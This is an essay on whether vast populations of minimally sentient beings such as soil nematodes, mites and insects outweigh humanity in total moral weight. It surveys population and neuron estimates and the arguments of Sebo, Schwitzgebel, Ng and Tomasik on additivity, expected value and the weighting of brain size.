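# Do vast numbers of minimally sentient systems dominate total moral weight?

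## What is being counted: sentience, moral weight and the number of small minds

About 8 billion humans are alive today. The upper layer of the world's soils contains about 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, which are mostly tiny roundworms, or some 54 billion for every human. Nobody knows whether a nematode can feel anything. If it can, and if what it feels matters even slightly, there are so many nematodes that the combined value of their lives may exceed that of all human lives.

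The same reasoning extends to insects, to mites and perhaps one day to simple AI processes that cost almost nothing to run. The term *small minds* covers all such systems, which have at most minimal sentience and may have none. *Dominance* is the claim that the total moral weight of small minds exceeds that of all humans, usually by a large factor. Biology can settle only part of this claim. It also depends on how to compare feelings across species and on whether the value of individuals can simply be added together.

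### The terms

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An animal can detect damage and pull away from it without feeling anything bad, so behaviour alone rarely settles whether it is sentient.

Moral weight is how much one individual counts in a moral comparison, with a human set at 1. If a hen had a moral weight of 0.01, a hundred hens would count for as much as one person. One common explanation for why a hen might count for less is that it has a smaller welfare range. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel per unit of time, if it is sentient, as a fraction of the same distance for a human. If the best and worst a shrimp can feel are a hundredth as far apart as they are for a human, its welfare range is 0.01. For anyone who thinks that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them, the moral weight of an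 animal that is certainly sentient equals its welfare range. People who think some species or relationships matter more morally than others will not accept this.

Sentience is seldom certain, so welfare ranges can be given as expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Likewise, an animal with a 10% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.01 if it is sentient has an *expected* welfare range of 0.001. Usage varies, and *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025), an online post that estimates the yearly welfare of fifteen populations from cattle to nematodes, uses "welfare range" for the figure that already includes the probability of sentience.

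### The basic sum

Most attempts to compare populations use some version of one multiplication:

total welfare = number of individuals × probability of sentience × welfare range × quality of life

Quality of life is how well or badly life actually goes. It is 1 for a fully happy life, 0 for a neutral one, and negative where suffering outweighs pleasure. The result is measured in years of fully happy human life per year.

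In an invented example, 1,000 people are all certainly sentient, with a welfare range of 1 and a quality of life of 0.5. Their total is 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 500. A billion mites have a 1% probability of sentience, a welfare range of 0.001 and slightly bad lives, at −0.2. Their total is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × −0.2 = −2,000. The mites' suffering outweighs the people's happiness four times over, although each mite contributes only two millionths of a unit. If the probability of sentience falls to 0.1%, the mites' total shrinks to −200 and the people's happiness outweighs it. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them changes that group's total tenfold.

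The −2,000 is an average of two possible totals, zero if mites are not sentient and −200,000 if they are. Having a large population does not bring the actual total closer to this average, because mites are built alike, so probably either nearly all of them are sentient or nearly all are not. Whether such an average should guide decisions is a separate dispute.

The multiplication also assumes that the distance from neutral to a fully happy life is the same share of the welfare range in every species. Otherwise the products are not comparable between species, because the welfare range measures the whole distance from worst to best, whereas the quality scale takes a fully happy life as its unit. The best and worst states need not be equally far from neutral. Grilo puts farmed shrimps at −8.77 on the quality scale, which means a year of their lives is almost nine times as bad as a fully happy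 year would be good.

Nematodes and humans have equal total capacity for welfare if the expected welfare range of a nematode is about 1.8 × 10^-11 of a human's, or one part in 54 billion. If it is higher than that, nematodes have the greater total capacity.

### How many there are

The estimate of 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes, plus or minus 0.64 × 10^20, comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They gathered 6,759 soil samples from every continent, with the worms extracted and counted under a microscope. Median density ranged from 81 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts to 2,329 in tundra. The researchers averaged the samples within squares of about one kilometre, excluded the few Antarctic squares, and trained a machine-learning model to predict density from 73 maps of climate, soil,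 vegetation and terrain. They then applied the model to the world's land surface, converted worms per gram into worms per square metre for the top 15 cm of soil, and added up the squares.

The true uncertainty in the nematode count is wider than the 15% error suggests. The model explained 43% of the variation between samples it was not trained on. The team argues that such errors matter less over large regions than at single sites, which is reasonable for a global sum. Two other problems do not average out, and both push the estimate down. The count omits the litter on top of the soil, where tropical nematodes can be dense, and extraction sometimes recovers fewer than half of the worms in a sample. Geisen told Grilo that perhaps 90% of soil nematodes live in the layer the team studied, a guess that raises the total to 4.89 × 10^20. Even if the published number were ten times too high, there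 would still be 5 billion nematodes per human.

Soil nematodes vastly outnumber humans, but their total mass is similar. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate that these worms contain 82% as much carbon as all human bodies. The difference in numbers is so large because an average soil nematode weighs less than a millionth of a gram.

Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, are the next largest population on land. For *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) collected about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They used a simpler method than the one for nematodes, multiplying the average density of each group in each biome, such as boreal forest or cropland, by the biome's area. They estimated that there are about 10^19 soil arthropods (range 0.5 to 2 × 10^19), or more than a billion per human. Some 95% are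 mites and springtails (tiny, wingless relatives of the insects), and about two-thirds of those are mites. Arthropods living above ground are bigger and add little to the count.

Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately widened their range to allow for some systematic error. They list several reasons for caution, including that biologists tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when arthropods are plentiful. A separate project gives some reassurance on springtails. In *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, Potapov, Guerra and colleagues (2023) estimated that there are about 2 × 10^18 of them, which is within Rosenberg and colleagues' range of 1 to 6 × 10^18.

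Ants are far fewer, and until recently the figures were largely guesswork. Earlier estimates mostly assumed that ants make up about 1% of the world's insects, and took the number of insects from an extrapolation of densities in south-eastern England. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, trace the first published figure to a 1983 children's book. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, instead built their estimate from field data in 489 studies. They estimated from leaf-litter samples that 3 × 10^15 ants forage on the ground. Adding ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest brought the total to 19.8 × 10^15, plus or minus 5 × 10^15, or about 2.5 million per human.

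They call this conservative because it leaves out boreal forests, underground habitats and all brood. Rosenberg and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10^16 for ants in soil and litter alone, with a range of 1 to 9 × 10^16. Fayle and Klimes expect the count to rise as data improve, but they also warn that if ant specialists prefer to sample undisturbed sites, extrapolating from those sites will overstate the number of ants on land that people have altered.

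All these counts are of animals alive at one time. Multiplying them by a year gives animal-years, so the total doesn't depend on how quickly individuals die and are replaced. None of the counts includes animals in the sea.

### How many neurons each one has

No instrument measures a welfare range, so researchers often use the number of neurons as a rough guide to how much an animal might feel. They disagree on how fast moral weight should fall as that number falls. The usual figures, which differ a good deal in quality, are 86 billion for a human, 250,000 for an ant and 302 for an adult *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the nematode that laboratories study most.

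The human figure is a measurement, but it is based on few brains. A team led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel blended brain tissue into a uniform liquid, stained the cell nuclei, counted those in small samples and scaled up. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the data and found that they came from four men. With so few brains, the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion neurons. The only other study of this kind Goriely could find used five elderly women and implies an average of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap between the two studies, but it hardly matters for comparisons with a worm.

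The figure of 250,000 that Grilo uses for ants comes from Wikipedia and is probably too high. Godfrey and Gronenberg, in *Ant brains*, applied the blending method to a few ant species and found roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells, depending on species and body size. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reported a count of about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant from the same laboratory. These counts include all brain cells, so the number of neurons is even lower.

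Careful counts of a single species can also disagree. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, found 199,380 neurons in the brain of a fruit fly, while the full wiring diagram used in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* contains 139,255. In some species, the number of brain cells also differs by sex. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, found that females of a desert bee averaged 1.44 million brain cells and males 0.89 million.

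The most certain neuron count is the 302 of *C. elegans*. Biologists had reconstructed the animal's complete wiring diagram by 1986, and *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila* (2026) traces later work on the fly back to that achievement. But *C. elegans* is one species, and many worms in the soil are juveniles with fewer neurons. Grilo asked a chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the neuron counts of the typical soil nematode, mite and springtail, and used its guesses. These are at least possible, since the smallest known insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, and one wasp species has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus, according to the review *Arthropod spatial cognition*.

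Grilo's inputs, and the total number of neurons that they imply for each population, are as follows.

| Population | Number alive | Neurons in each | Basis of the neuron figure | All neurons (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.09 × 10^9 | 86 billion | Measured, four brains | 1 |
| Soil ants | 5 × 10^16 | 250,000 | Wikipedia; above measured counts | 18 |
| Soil springtails | 3.17 × 10^18 | 6,000 | Chatbot's guess | 27 |
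| Soil mites | 6.33 × 10^18 | 2,750 | Chatbot's guess | 25 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.89 × 10^20 | 240 | Chatbot's guess; 302 in adult *C. elegans* | 169 |

The result in the ant row depends heavily on the assumed population and neuron count. With 2 × 10^16 ants and 100,000 neurons in each, the total drops from 18 times the human total to about three times. The nematode result is more robust, since 4.4 × 10^20 worms with 302 neurons each would give about 190 times the human total.

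### Four meanings of "dominate"

People who say that small minds dominate may be referring to any of four quantities. The same facts can make the claim true of one quantity and false of another, as the example of the invented people and mites shows.

Total capacity for welfare is the number of individuals multiplied by their expected welfare range. The billion mites have a capacity of 10,000 and the thousand people a capacity of 1,000, so the mites dominate by a factor of ten. This capacity doesn't depend on how their lives go, and would be the same if every mite spent its whole life in a neutral state.

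The amount of actual welfare does depend on how lives go. It is the total of the good and the bad, with neither cancelling the other, so a life at −0.2 counts as much as a life at +0.2. By this measure the mites have 2,000 and the people 500. Someone who asks where most of the world's joy and misery is found is asking about this quantity.

Net value is the good minus the bad. Suppose half of the mites live at +0.2 and half at −0.2. There is as much actual welfare among them as before, but their net value is zero, so the people's 500 is now larger. For real soil animals, it is uncertain even whether welfare is positive or negative. Grilo assigns them −0.25, calls it a guess, and recommends research into whether nematodes have good or bad lives even above the charitable fund that the post favours.

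A population's share of total welfare can differ from its share of the welfare that a choice changes. A medicine that raises each person's welfare from 0.5 to 0.6 and doesn't affect the mites adds 100 units, all of them human, whatever the mites' total. Draining a marsh that holds a tenth of the mites prevents 200 units of suffering, if their lives are as bad as first supposed, and the mites then account for most of the change in welfare. Grilo, whose totals put soil animals far ahead of humans, makes the same distinction, arguing that the aim is to raise welfare as much as possible per dollar and that the population with the largest total need not be the one where a dollar raises welfare most.

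## The argument that small minds outweigh humanity

People who think small minds outweigh humanity argue that an animal's pain still counts even if the animal is tiny and strange. They conclude that, because there are so many of these animals, anyone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs should accept that most of what matters on Earth happens to animals people hardly notice.

### How the argument developed

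The idea of measuring every animal's welfare in the same way owes much to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) called for a science to study which species can feel and whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering. He defined an animal's welfare over a period as its net happiness, a definition that isn't specific to humans. On a graph of how strongly the animal feels at each moment, with good feelings above a neutral line and bad ones below, welfare is the area above the line minus the area below it.

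Ng also argued that most wild animals that can feel probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. A common scallop may release two million eggs in one spawning, and an American lobster 8,500. If the population is stable, nearly all the offspring die before they can breed, and many starve or are eaten by predators. In an interview, *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, Ng said the 1995 paper had more potential to reduce suffering than all of Ng's work in economics.

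Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the earlier paper's mathematical model. The corrected model leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates in nature. This doesn't undermine the claim that small minds outweigh humanity in total capacity for welfare.

The essayist Brian Tomasik has argued since 2009 that wild animals suffer on too vast a scale for animal advocates to ignore. In 2010 the philosopher Oscar Horta used facts about reproduction and early death to argue against the idyllic view of nature. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) built on their work and posed a puzzle for utilitarians, who hold that we should maximize total welfare. If insects have more total welfare than humans, utilitarians should prioritize insects, other things being equal. In a 2025 post, Grilo compared the total welfare of soil animals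 and humans numerically, and soil animals came out far ahead under most of the assumptions tried.

### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Small minds have some expected welfare. There is a chance above zero that they are sentient, and if they are, what they feel matters to some degree.
2. A single scale can measure both their welfare and ours.
3. From humans down to small minds, the weight of each individual falls more slowly than the number of individuals rises.
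4. Value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the plain sum of the values of its parts.
5. In deciding what to do, we should go by expected value.

The conclusion is that small minds outweigh humans in expectation and so should take priority, other things being equal.

Suppose there are *n* small minds for every human, each with an expected weight of *w*, where a human's weight is 1. The first two premises guarantee that *w* is greater than zero on the human scale. Given additivity, the small minds' total expected weight is *n* × *w* for every human. The third premise means that *w* is greater than 1/*n*, so *n* × *w* is greater than 1. The final premise makes this expected total a guide to action. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

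Strictly, these premises establish dominance only in total capacity for welfare, and not in actual welfare or net value.

In support of the first premise, Sebo argues that nobody has direct access to any mind except their own, so it would be rash to put the probability of sentience at exactly zero, even for microbes. Sebo's estimate for insects is much higher, at 20 to 40%, according to the Vox interview *What’s more likely to be sentient* (2026). Evolution may provide a reason for lower estimates. Ng argued that consciousness uses energy, so it should persist only in species that can use it to choose between responses. An animal with only fixed reactions would therefore not be conscious. Ng considered it debatable whether invertebrates are flexible enough.

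Ng defended the single scale by comparing the feeling of seeing a beautiful landscape with that of drinking a nice cup of tea. The two feel quite different, but Ng has no preference between them if they are equally intense, last equally long and have the same side effects. So differences in quality, as far as they matter, reduce to differences in quantity. In a later article, Ng added that even mild reforms, such as larger cages for hens or a ban on cutting up live eels, depend on some comparison of welfare between species. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. But a rough comparison is enough to justify a larger cage, whereas the claim that nematodes dominate total moral weight depends on a scale that still works for values tens of billions of times smaller than a human's.

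Under the third premise, a single small mind may count for very little. Sebo accepts that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. But soil nematodes together have well over a hundred times as many neurons as all humans, so they would far outweigh humanity even if moral weight were strictly proportional to neuron count, before any discount for doubt about their sentience.

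Ordinary cases make additivity appealing. It is worse for two people to be in pain than for one, and the second person's pain seems no less bad because somebody else is also suffering. People also already take small chances of serious harm into account, as expected value reasoning requires. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sebo gives the example of drunk driving, which is wrong even if a given trip has only a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. The example doesn't establish that far smaller chances should also count. *Pascal's bugging*, Sebo's name for the claim that huge populations can take priority even if they are very unlikely to be sentient, requires counting those smaller chances.

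Each of the main rival views denies a different part of the argument. On the care-based account, for example, what we decide to care about partly determines which systems count as sentient, and to what degree.

| Premise | How a critic can deny it |
|---|---|
| Small minds have some expected welfare | A few hundred neurons cannot produce any feeling, so the probability is zero. On a care-based account, there may be no fact about the matter that is independent of what we care about. |
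| One scale covers them and us | Human and insect welfare differ in kind. On a care-based account, any common scale partly reflects our own choices. |
| Weight falls more slowly than numbers rise | Weight falls much faster than the number of neurons does. |
| Value is additive | No number of very small values adds up to a large one. |
| We should go by expected value | We may ignore tiny probabilities, or rights, relationships and moral rank should set priorities instead of totals. |

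### From the repugnant to the rebugnant conclusion

Philosophers debated additivity long before anyone applied it to insects. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the repugnant conclusion, which is that if only total welfare matters, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better.

Sebo illustrates this with a population of one million people who have one million units of pleasure each, a total of one trillion. A second population has two million people with 999,999 units each. Everyone in it is almost as happy and the total is nearly twice as large, so many people would judge it better. The next has four million people with 999,998 units each, and the one after that has eight million with 999,997.

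After 999,999 doublings, each person has a single unit and the number of people has more than 300,000 digits. Sebo describes the total as nearly doubling even at the end, which isn't quite right. The last step doubles the population but halves each person's units from two to one, so the total stays the same. By then the total is so far above the original trillion that the error makes no difference to the argument.

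Even without the long series, a trillion and one people with one unit each would have a higher total than the first million. The series is meant to make it hard to deny that the larger population is better, because almost every step looks like an improvement. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step made things worse, or deny that a chain of improvements must lead to something better.

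Sebo applies the same idea across species and calls the result the *rebugnant conclusion*, which holds that a large population of small animals can be better than a small population of large ones. Suppose we have to choose between creating a few humans with a high average level of pleasure and a great many ants with a low but positive one. If the ants would have more pleasure in total, then on Sebo's utilitarian assumptions we should create the ants, other things being equal.

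The version with ants is in one way easier to accept than Parfit's. A human life with only one unit of pleasure sounds impoverished because we compare it with what the person might have had. But an ant with one unit might have as good a life as an ant can have, so the low average in the ant population need not mean that any ant is badly off for its kind.

Dominance does not depend on accepting either conclusion. Both concern which populations to bring into existence, whereas dominance can be a claim about animals already alive. Someone who sees nothing good in creating extra happy ants would reject the rebugnant conclusion, but could still think that the suffering of existing ants adds up and that small minds outweigh humans. Rejecting additivity would block both the rebugnant conclusion and dominance only if the rejection also covered existing individuals.

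### Sebo's reasons for accepting the conclusion

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory, though he expects practical obstacles to limit how often it applies. One reason is that its apparent absurdity is weak evidence against it, since our self-interest and biases would make it seem absurd even if it were true. Humans have an interest in believing that humans come first. Many of us are also prone to speciesism (prejudice in favour of our own species) and to a preference for the way things already are. And our concern hardly grows as the number of victims rises, a bias known as scope insensitivity.

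Bias can be a reason to discount the intuition that humans matter more, but it isn't evidence that they don't. Defenders of any theory that denies humans priority could cite the same bias, however weak their arguments. So the case that small minds outweigh humanity still depends on its premises, and pointing out bias only removes one objection to them.

Sebo's other main reason for accepting the conclusion is that he finds it more acceptable than giving up part of his version of utilitarianism. The theory has three parts, and dropping any of them could block the conclusion. Without hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, it may be possible to deny that the good of a human and the good of an ant are comparable, an option for which Sebo cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Without the claim that a world is better when it contains more pleasure in total, the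 ants' larger total need not make their world better. Someone who rejects the duty to maximise can agree that the world full of ants is better and still deny that anyone has to bring it about. Sebo allows that others may prefer to give up one of these parts.

Switching from total to average welfare would not put humans first either. In the interview with Vox, Sebo imagines a world with many insects and a few advanced AI systems, in which the insects have the most welfare in total, the AI systems have the most on average, and humans fall in between. In the 2023 paper, Sebo adds that a population like ours would look repugnant to a smaller number of beings with richer lives, because they would see a crowd of barely happy creatures. To a much larger number of simpler beings, humans would look like what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters, individuals who get so much out of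 resources that maximising welfare means favouring them over everyone else.

These comparisons make it harder to treat the human level of welfare as the natural standard. They are less effective against someone who prefers humans for a different reason, such as loyalty to one's own kind, since that preference never depended on humans having the highest total or average welfare. The interviewer took this kind of position, objecting that the rebugnant conclusion shows what is wrong with utilitarianism, because looking after our own survival is an inseparable part of human nature. Sebo replied that other nations and future generations have interests that together outweigh ours, yet we may still give ourselves some priority for practical reasons and because of our relationships. He thinks the same is true of other species.

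### Two calculations with insects

The smallest set of assumptions comes from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Sebo and two other authors. They suppose that the moral concern we owe to a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. They also suppose that insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity, and that there are about 10^19 insects. The total is then

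10^19 × 1/1,000,000 = 10^13

or the equivalent of ten trillion humans. With about 8 billion people alive, insects outweigh humanity by 1,250 to one.

If there is only a 10% chance that insects have this capacity, the ratio drops to 125 to one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong present this version as a problem for citizens' panels, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch, one of the reviewed authors, recommends for deciding how to treat animals that may be sentient. If each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its likelihood of being sentient and its degree of sentience, insects would have about a hundred seats for every seat given to humans.

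Their count is probably too high for insects alone, since it matches Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate for all soil arthropods, of which at most about 5 × 10^17 are insects. With this lower count, insects outweigh humans by about 62 to one if they certainly have a millionth of our capacity, and by about six to one if the chance of that is 10%. In the 10% case, a further tenfold cut in any of the inputs would make humans outweigh insects.

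The other calculation starts from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character has engineered a gnat called the yayfly. As an adult, it does almost nothing except lay eggs and feel overwhelming joy for a few hours before it dies. In the blog post *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asks whether resources that could sustain one human would do more good if we used them to breed yayflies. With the resources that keep one person alive for a day, a breeding system produces 100 million flies, which together weigh about as much as a large person. Each fly has a one-in-1,000 chance of being sentient and, if it is, gets a millionth of the pleasure of a whole human lifetime. The comparison runs for 100,000 days, the length Schwitzgebel assigns to a human life.

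100,000,000 flies per day × 100,000 days × 1/1,000,000 of a lifetime's pleasure × 1/1,000 chance of sentience = 10,000

The flies are therefore worth 10,000 human lifetimes of pleasure in expectation, compared with one for the human. Schwitzgebel's post gives 1,000, but its inputs multiply to 10,000.

The assumptions favor the flies more than they appear to. Schwitzgebel rounded the lifespan up to 100,000 days, or 274 years, for simplicity. With a more realistic 30,000 days, or 82 years, the breeding system runs for less time and the answer falls to 3,000.

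The pleasure assigned to each fly matters much more. A life of 30,000 days contains 720,000 hours, so a millionth of its pleasure is what an average person gets in about 43 minutes. If a yayfly fits that into three hours, it feels about a quarter as much pleasure per hour as a person does. If it instead felt a millionth as much per hour, the flies' expected total would be only about an eightieth of the human's, and the person would be the better use of resources. The conclusion in favor of the flies therefore depends on assuming that they feel pleasure almost as intensely as people do. That may be a fair assumption for an insect designed to feel intense pleasure, but it is a much stronger one than the word "millionth" suggests.

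The two calculations also measure different things. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare the total interests of populations that already exist. The yayfly case compares what the same resources could produce, so it applies directly to choices about how to use them. Creating yayflies could be an excellent use of resources even if existing insects added little to total moral weight.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

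Schwitzgebel ends the post on yayflies by inviting readers who dislike the result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. In the review essay, he and Sinnott-Armstrong also leave the question open, defending only the conditional claim that if certain common ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it usually receives. They are "of two minds" about how to respond. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, and the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

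We can't consistently accept all the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, but logic alone doesn't determine whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. That choice depends on what we are more confident of. Someone who is surer that humans come first than that value is additive has a reason to doubt additivity, while someone who is surer of additivity has a reason to accept that small minds outweigh humanity.

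Whether to accept the argument therefore depends partly on how much to trust a strong intuition about a case so far from ordinary life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say our moral intuitions might fail here, as our sense of how a thrown rock moves would fail for light near a black hole, but they don't claim that our moral intuitions do fail.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong test the intuition with a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. With the inputs from their calculation, the colony is worth ten people if ants are certainly sentient and one person if the chance is 10%. These figures don't account for the neighbour losing many more years of life than an ant would. Most people would save the neighbour without calculating. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Sebo's 2025 book, *The Moral Circle*, never directly addresses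 such a choice, even though its principles seem to put the answer in doubt.

They also point out that several claims can each be worth taking seriously even if their combination is not. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. So a person can find every step plausible and still reasonably think the argument probably fails somewhere.

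Rejecting utilitarianism may not avoid the problem. Sebo adopts the theory partly for simplicity, and argues that anyone who accepts a duty to help others or a duty to avoid harm faces a version of the same difficulty. Sometimes we will be able to help, or avoid harming, either a few large animals or a great many small ones, and we will need some way to choose.

Sebo is right that the question arises for nearly everyone, but a duty of beneficence doesn't require the utilitarian answer. Such a duty might leave us free to choose whom to help, or be stronger towards those we have a relationship with. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post made the bolder claim that avoiding the rebugnant conclusion requires rejecting both classical utilitarianism and beneficentrism, the philosopher Richard Chappell's term for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important. The commenter reasoned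 that if pleasure is part of welfare and more welfare is always better, enough happy insects will still outweigh humanity. But that follows only if the pleasures of separate insects add up without limit, which people can deny while still considering it deeply important to help others.

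## The view that moral weight is a choice about what to care about

Brian Tomasik, whose essays on wild animals helped to start the debate, holds the care-based account, on which an insect's moral weight depends partly on what we decide to care about. He rejects the assumption, made in the argument for dominance, that this weight is an unknown number that better science or philosophy might one day discover. If he is right, we can conclude that small minds dominate total moral weight only given a certain way of caring, and perhaps we could choose a way of caring that gives humans more total weight than small minds.

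### No fact about how much an insect counts

Tomasik sets out this position in "Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?", an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He thinks the question in the title has no right answer. In his view, "conscious emotion" is a category into which we sort mental operations, and we choose how to measure the amount of it in a brain, guided by the features of minds we find morally compelling. People can argue about which measure best fits their intuitions, but Tomasik writes that "it's up to your heart to decide", so nobody has to accept any of them.

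On this view, facts matter to moral weight but don't settle it. Two people can agree on every figure for rent, crime and parkland and still rank cities differently for quality of life, because no measurement determines how much rent a park is worth. Similarly, biologists could map every neuron in an ant and still leave open how much its distress matters compared with a human's.

Tomasik doesn't dismiss insects, though this view would let him. He is undecided between weighting animals by brain size and weighting them equally, and counts this among the moral questions he is least sure about. He is confident only that neither is right in its pure form. If soil nematodes are sentient, together they outweigh humans under either policy, but by a far larger factor under equal weighting.

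### Arguments for giving larger brains more weight

One argument, which Tomasik credits to Robert Wiblin, compares a mouse with an imaginary Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery that lets it do much more. The extra abilities must count for something, according to this argument. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how much they count for. The argument also works best when one brain contains the other, which isn't the case for humans and ants.

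Larger brains also do more things at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and the brain regions most involved in pleasure are also about a thousand times larger (about a cubic centimetre, compared with a cubic millimetre). Other things we value seem to scale similarly. Someone who cared about companies for their own sake would presumably care more about General Electric than about a two-person start-up, and cutting a large painting into four pieces wouldn't make it four times as valuable.

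The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a digital brain that runs on thick wires. Someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire, splitting the brain into two halves that each carry out the same computation independently. If this doesn't double the amount of experience, each half must be worth half of the original, so the thick brain was already worth two thin ones.

Bostrom himself thinks the insulator does turn one mind into two, because the halves can no longer affect each other. On his view, the thickness of the wires never mattered. Tomasik is inclined to agree, and remarks in a 2012 note on his forum post *Sentience and brain size* (2009) that consciousness is not conserved the way mass and energy are. The case therefore gives little support to weighting by size. It does raise a problem for anyone who counts minds, because if the insulators go into only some of the wires, the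 number of minds seems to lie between one and two.

Physical size alone is a poor measure of moral weight. A computer made of Lego and a microscopic one could run the same program, and Tomasik sees no reason to care more about the Lego one. It also seems wrong to give a brain extra weight for taking more steps to do the same job.

### Arguments for counting animals equally

The case for equality starts from the animal's own point of view. Tomasik imagines Harry, a human doing jumping jacks to music. Harry's knee sends 500 pain signals while his brain generates 500 "I like this" messages, and he wonders whether to stop. After a minute the pain drops to 50 signals, so he carries on and hardly notices it. Tomasik also imagines Sam, a snail moving towards an object that arouses him, with 5 "I like this" messages in his nervous system. When an experimenter gives Sam a shock that produces 50 pain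 messages, he recoils at once.

Harry and Sam end up with the same number of pain signals, but Sam's pain overwhelms everything else in his small nervous system. If what matters is how bad an experience is for whoever has it, Sam's 50 signals seem far worse than Harry's. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that if all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, Harry could still make most of his choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and richer. Tomasik replied that Sam would say the same if his own feelings became weaker. Each can compare his present feelings with his past ones but not with the other's, so on a care-based account we have to choose how to weigh Harry's pain against Sam's.

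Our attitudes to other humans also favour equality. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, and people differ widely in cognitive ability, yet few of us think this makes anyone's suffering count for less. Tomasik also imagines a mad scientist who moves half of your brain into another body and helps both halves recover. Most of us would think the two resulting people together deserve more concern than you did alone, although the amount of brain tissue is the same.

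Tomasik illustrates a drawback of pure equality with a branch predictor, a circuit in a computer chip that guesses which way a program will go next so that the chip can prepare the right instructions in advance. If we treat it as a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Pure equality would then give the wrong guess the same weight as the worst thing that can happen to a zebra, such as being torn apart while conscious. Tomasik finds the wrong guess trivial by comparison.

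An egalitarian could deny that the circuit is an agent, or set a minimum level of complexity and treat everything above it equally. Tomasik dislikes such a threshold because two almost identical systems on either side of it would have completely different weights. He also notes that we could describe the circuit's goal as keeping delays short, in which case one wrong guess would be far from the worst outcome. How badly things are going for such a simple system therefore depends on how we describe it, which weakens the appeal to the system's own point of view.

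### A middle course

Tomasik leans towards giving larger brains more weight, but not in full proportion to their neuron counts. On his figures, a bee has 950,000 neurons and a human 100 billion, so proportional weighting would make a human's suffering count for 105,263 times as much as a comparable bee's. He thinks this is too much because many human neurons have nothing to do with pain, and evolution has probably made bee brains more efficient. Each neuron in a small brain also contributes a larger share of what the brain does. Researchers who counted distinct behaviours found 59 in honeybee workers and 22 in moose.

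His own intuition is that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 100,000 times as many neurons. But in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, he suggests that one human's suffering might count for as much as that of thousands of insects. His two intuitions differ at least tenfold, though differences between insects may explain part of the gap.

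A large brain may contain many parts that resemble small brains, but an injury doesn't make all of them suffer. Tomasik pictures a human brain as a million "insects" of 100,000 neurons each and supposes that a tenth of the insects are suffering at any given moment. In his example, a punch in the face raises that number from 100,000 to 200,000. The punch therefore adds 100,000 units of suffering, which is a million to the power of 5/6. On this reckoning, the suffering from a single injury grows more slowly than the size of the brain.

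Over a lifetime, however, suffering is exactly proportional to brain size. A real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute of suffering in every ten. In the same ten minutes, the million parts of the human brain have a million minutes of suffering between them.

Tomasik admits that the example is contrived, and the power of 5/6 comes from the numbers he picked. If a punch made an extra tenth of the parts suffer in large brains of every size, the suffering from a punch would also grow in proportion to size among those brains. It is still true more generally that an injury can take over a small brain while leaving most of a large one working as usual. The lifetime comparison is the relevant one for total moral weight, and it gives small brains no extra weight.

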